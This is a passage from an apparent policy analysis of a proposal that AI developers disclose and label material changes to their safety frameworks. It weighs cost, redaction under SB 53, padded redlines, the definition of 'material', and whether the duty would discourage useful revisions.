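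Cost is probably the weakest objection. At 40 words an entry, the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would take about 3,400 words, roughly a quarter of the length of the account Anthropic published. The burden would be proportionally heavier for Microsoft, whose account of 21 changes ran to 291 words and would need about 840. Most of the cost would come from having lawyers decide which changes are material and in which direction each one goes. Some go in both directions, as Meta's new rule on high-risk models did, and a developer could label these "mixed" and explain both parts.

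Listing the changes to a framework exposes little sensitive detail, because anyone can already compare the two public texts. Risk assessments are more sensitive, because a list of changed assumptions might show attackers which safeguard the developer trusts least. SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect security or trade secrets, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The developer could disclose that it had become more optimistic about one safeguard and withhold the figure. METR's template would also have an independent expert comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

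Formal compliance is a more serious problem, as Zhu acknowledges. A developer could publish a redline that marks hundreds of edits and leave readers to find the five that matter. Zhu's proposal leaves some room for this because it accepts a redline as sufficient. It also asks for the direction of changes, which a redline doesn't show. Lawmakers could avoid this inconsistency by requiring both a redline and a list of material changes. They would also have to define "material", or developers could shorten their lists by calling changes clarifications. Zhu's six-part test is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has yet tested whether company lawyers would apply it consistently.

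The hardest objection to answer is that the duty might discourage useful updates. A company that has to label its own changes "weaker" may put off replacing a badly designed test, or save up its revisions for one large release. It may also write vaguer commitments, because it would never have to weaken a promise to take "appropriate measures". Zhu does not discuss this risk, and there is no direct evidence of how large it is. The annual reviews that SB 53 and the Code require limit how long a company can delay, but they don't address vague commitments.

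Lawmakers could reduce the burden by letting developers mark new commitments in the redline instead of listing them. In the eight revisions behind Zhu's rates, that would have removed 151 of 392 entries, including 57 of Meta's 81. Readers would lose little, since a new commitment doesn't take away anything they were relying on.

Even a complete list would not reveal the halved failure rate in the example above, because the proposal covers commitments in frameworks and the rate is an assumption in a risk assessment. To cover the rate, the law would also have to make developers list the assumptions behind each risk estimate and report any material change in them, whether it raises or lowers the estimate.
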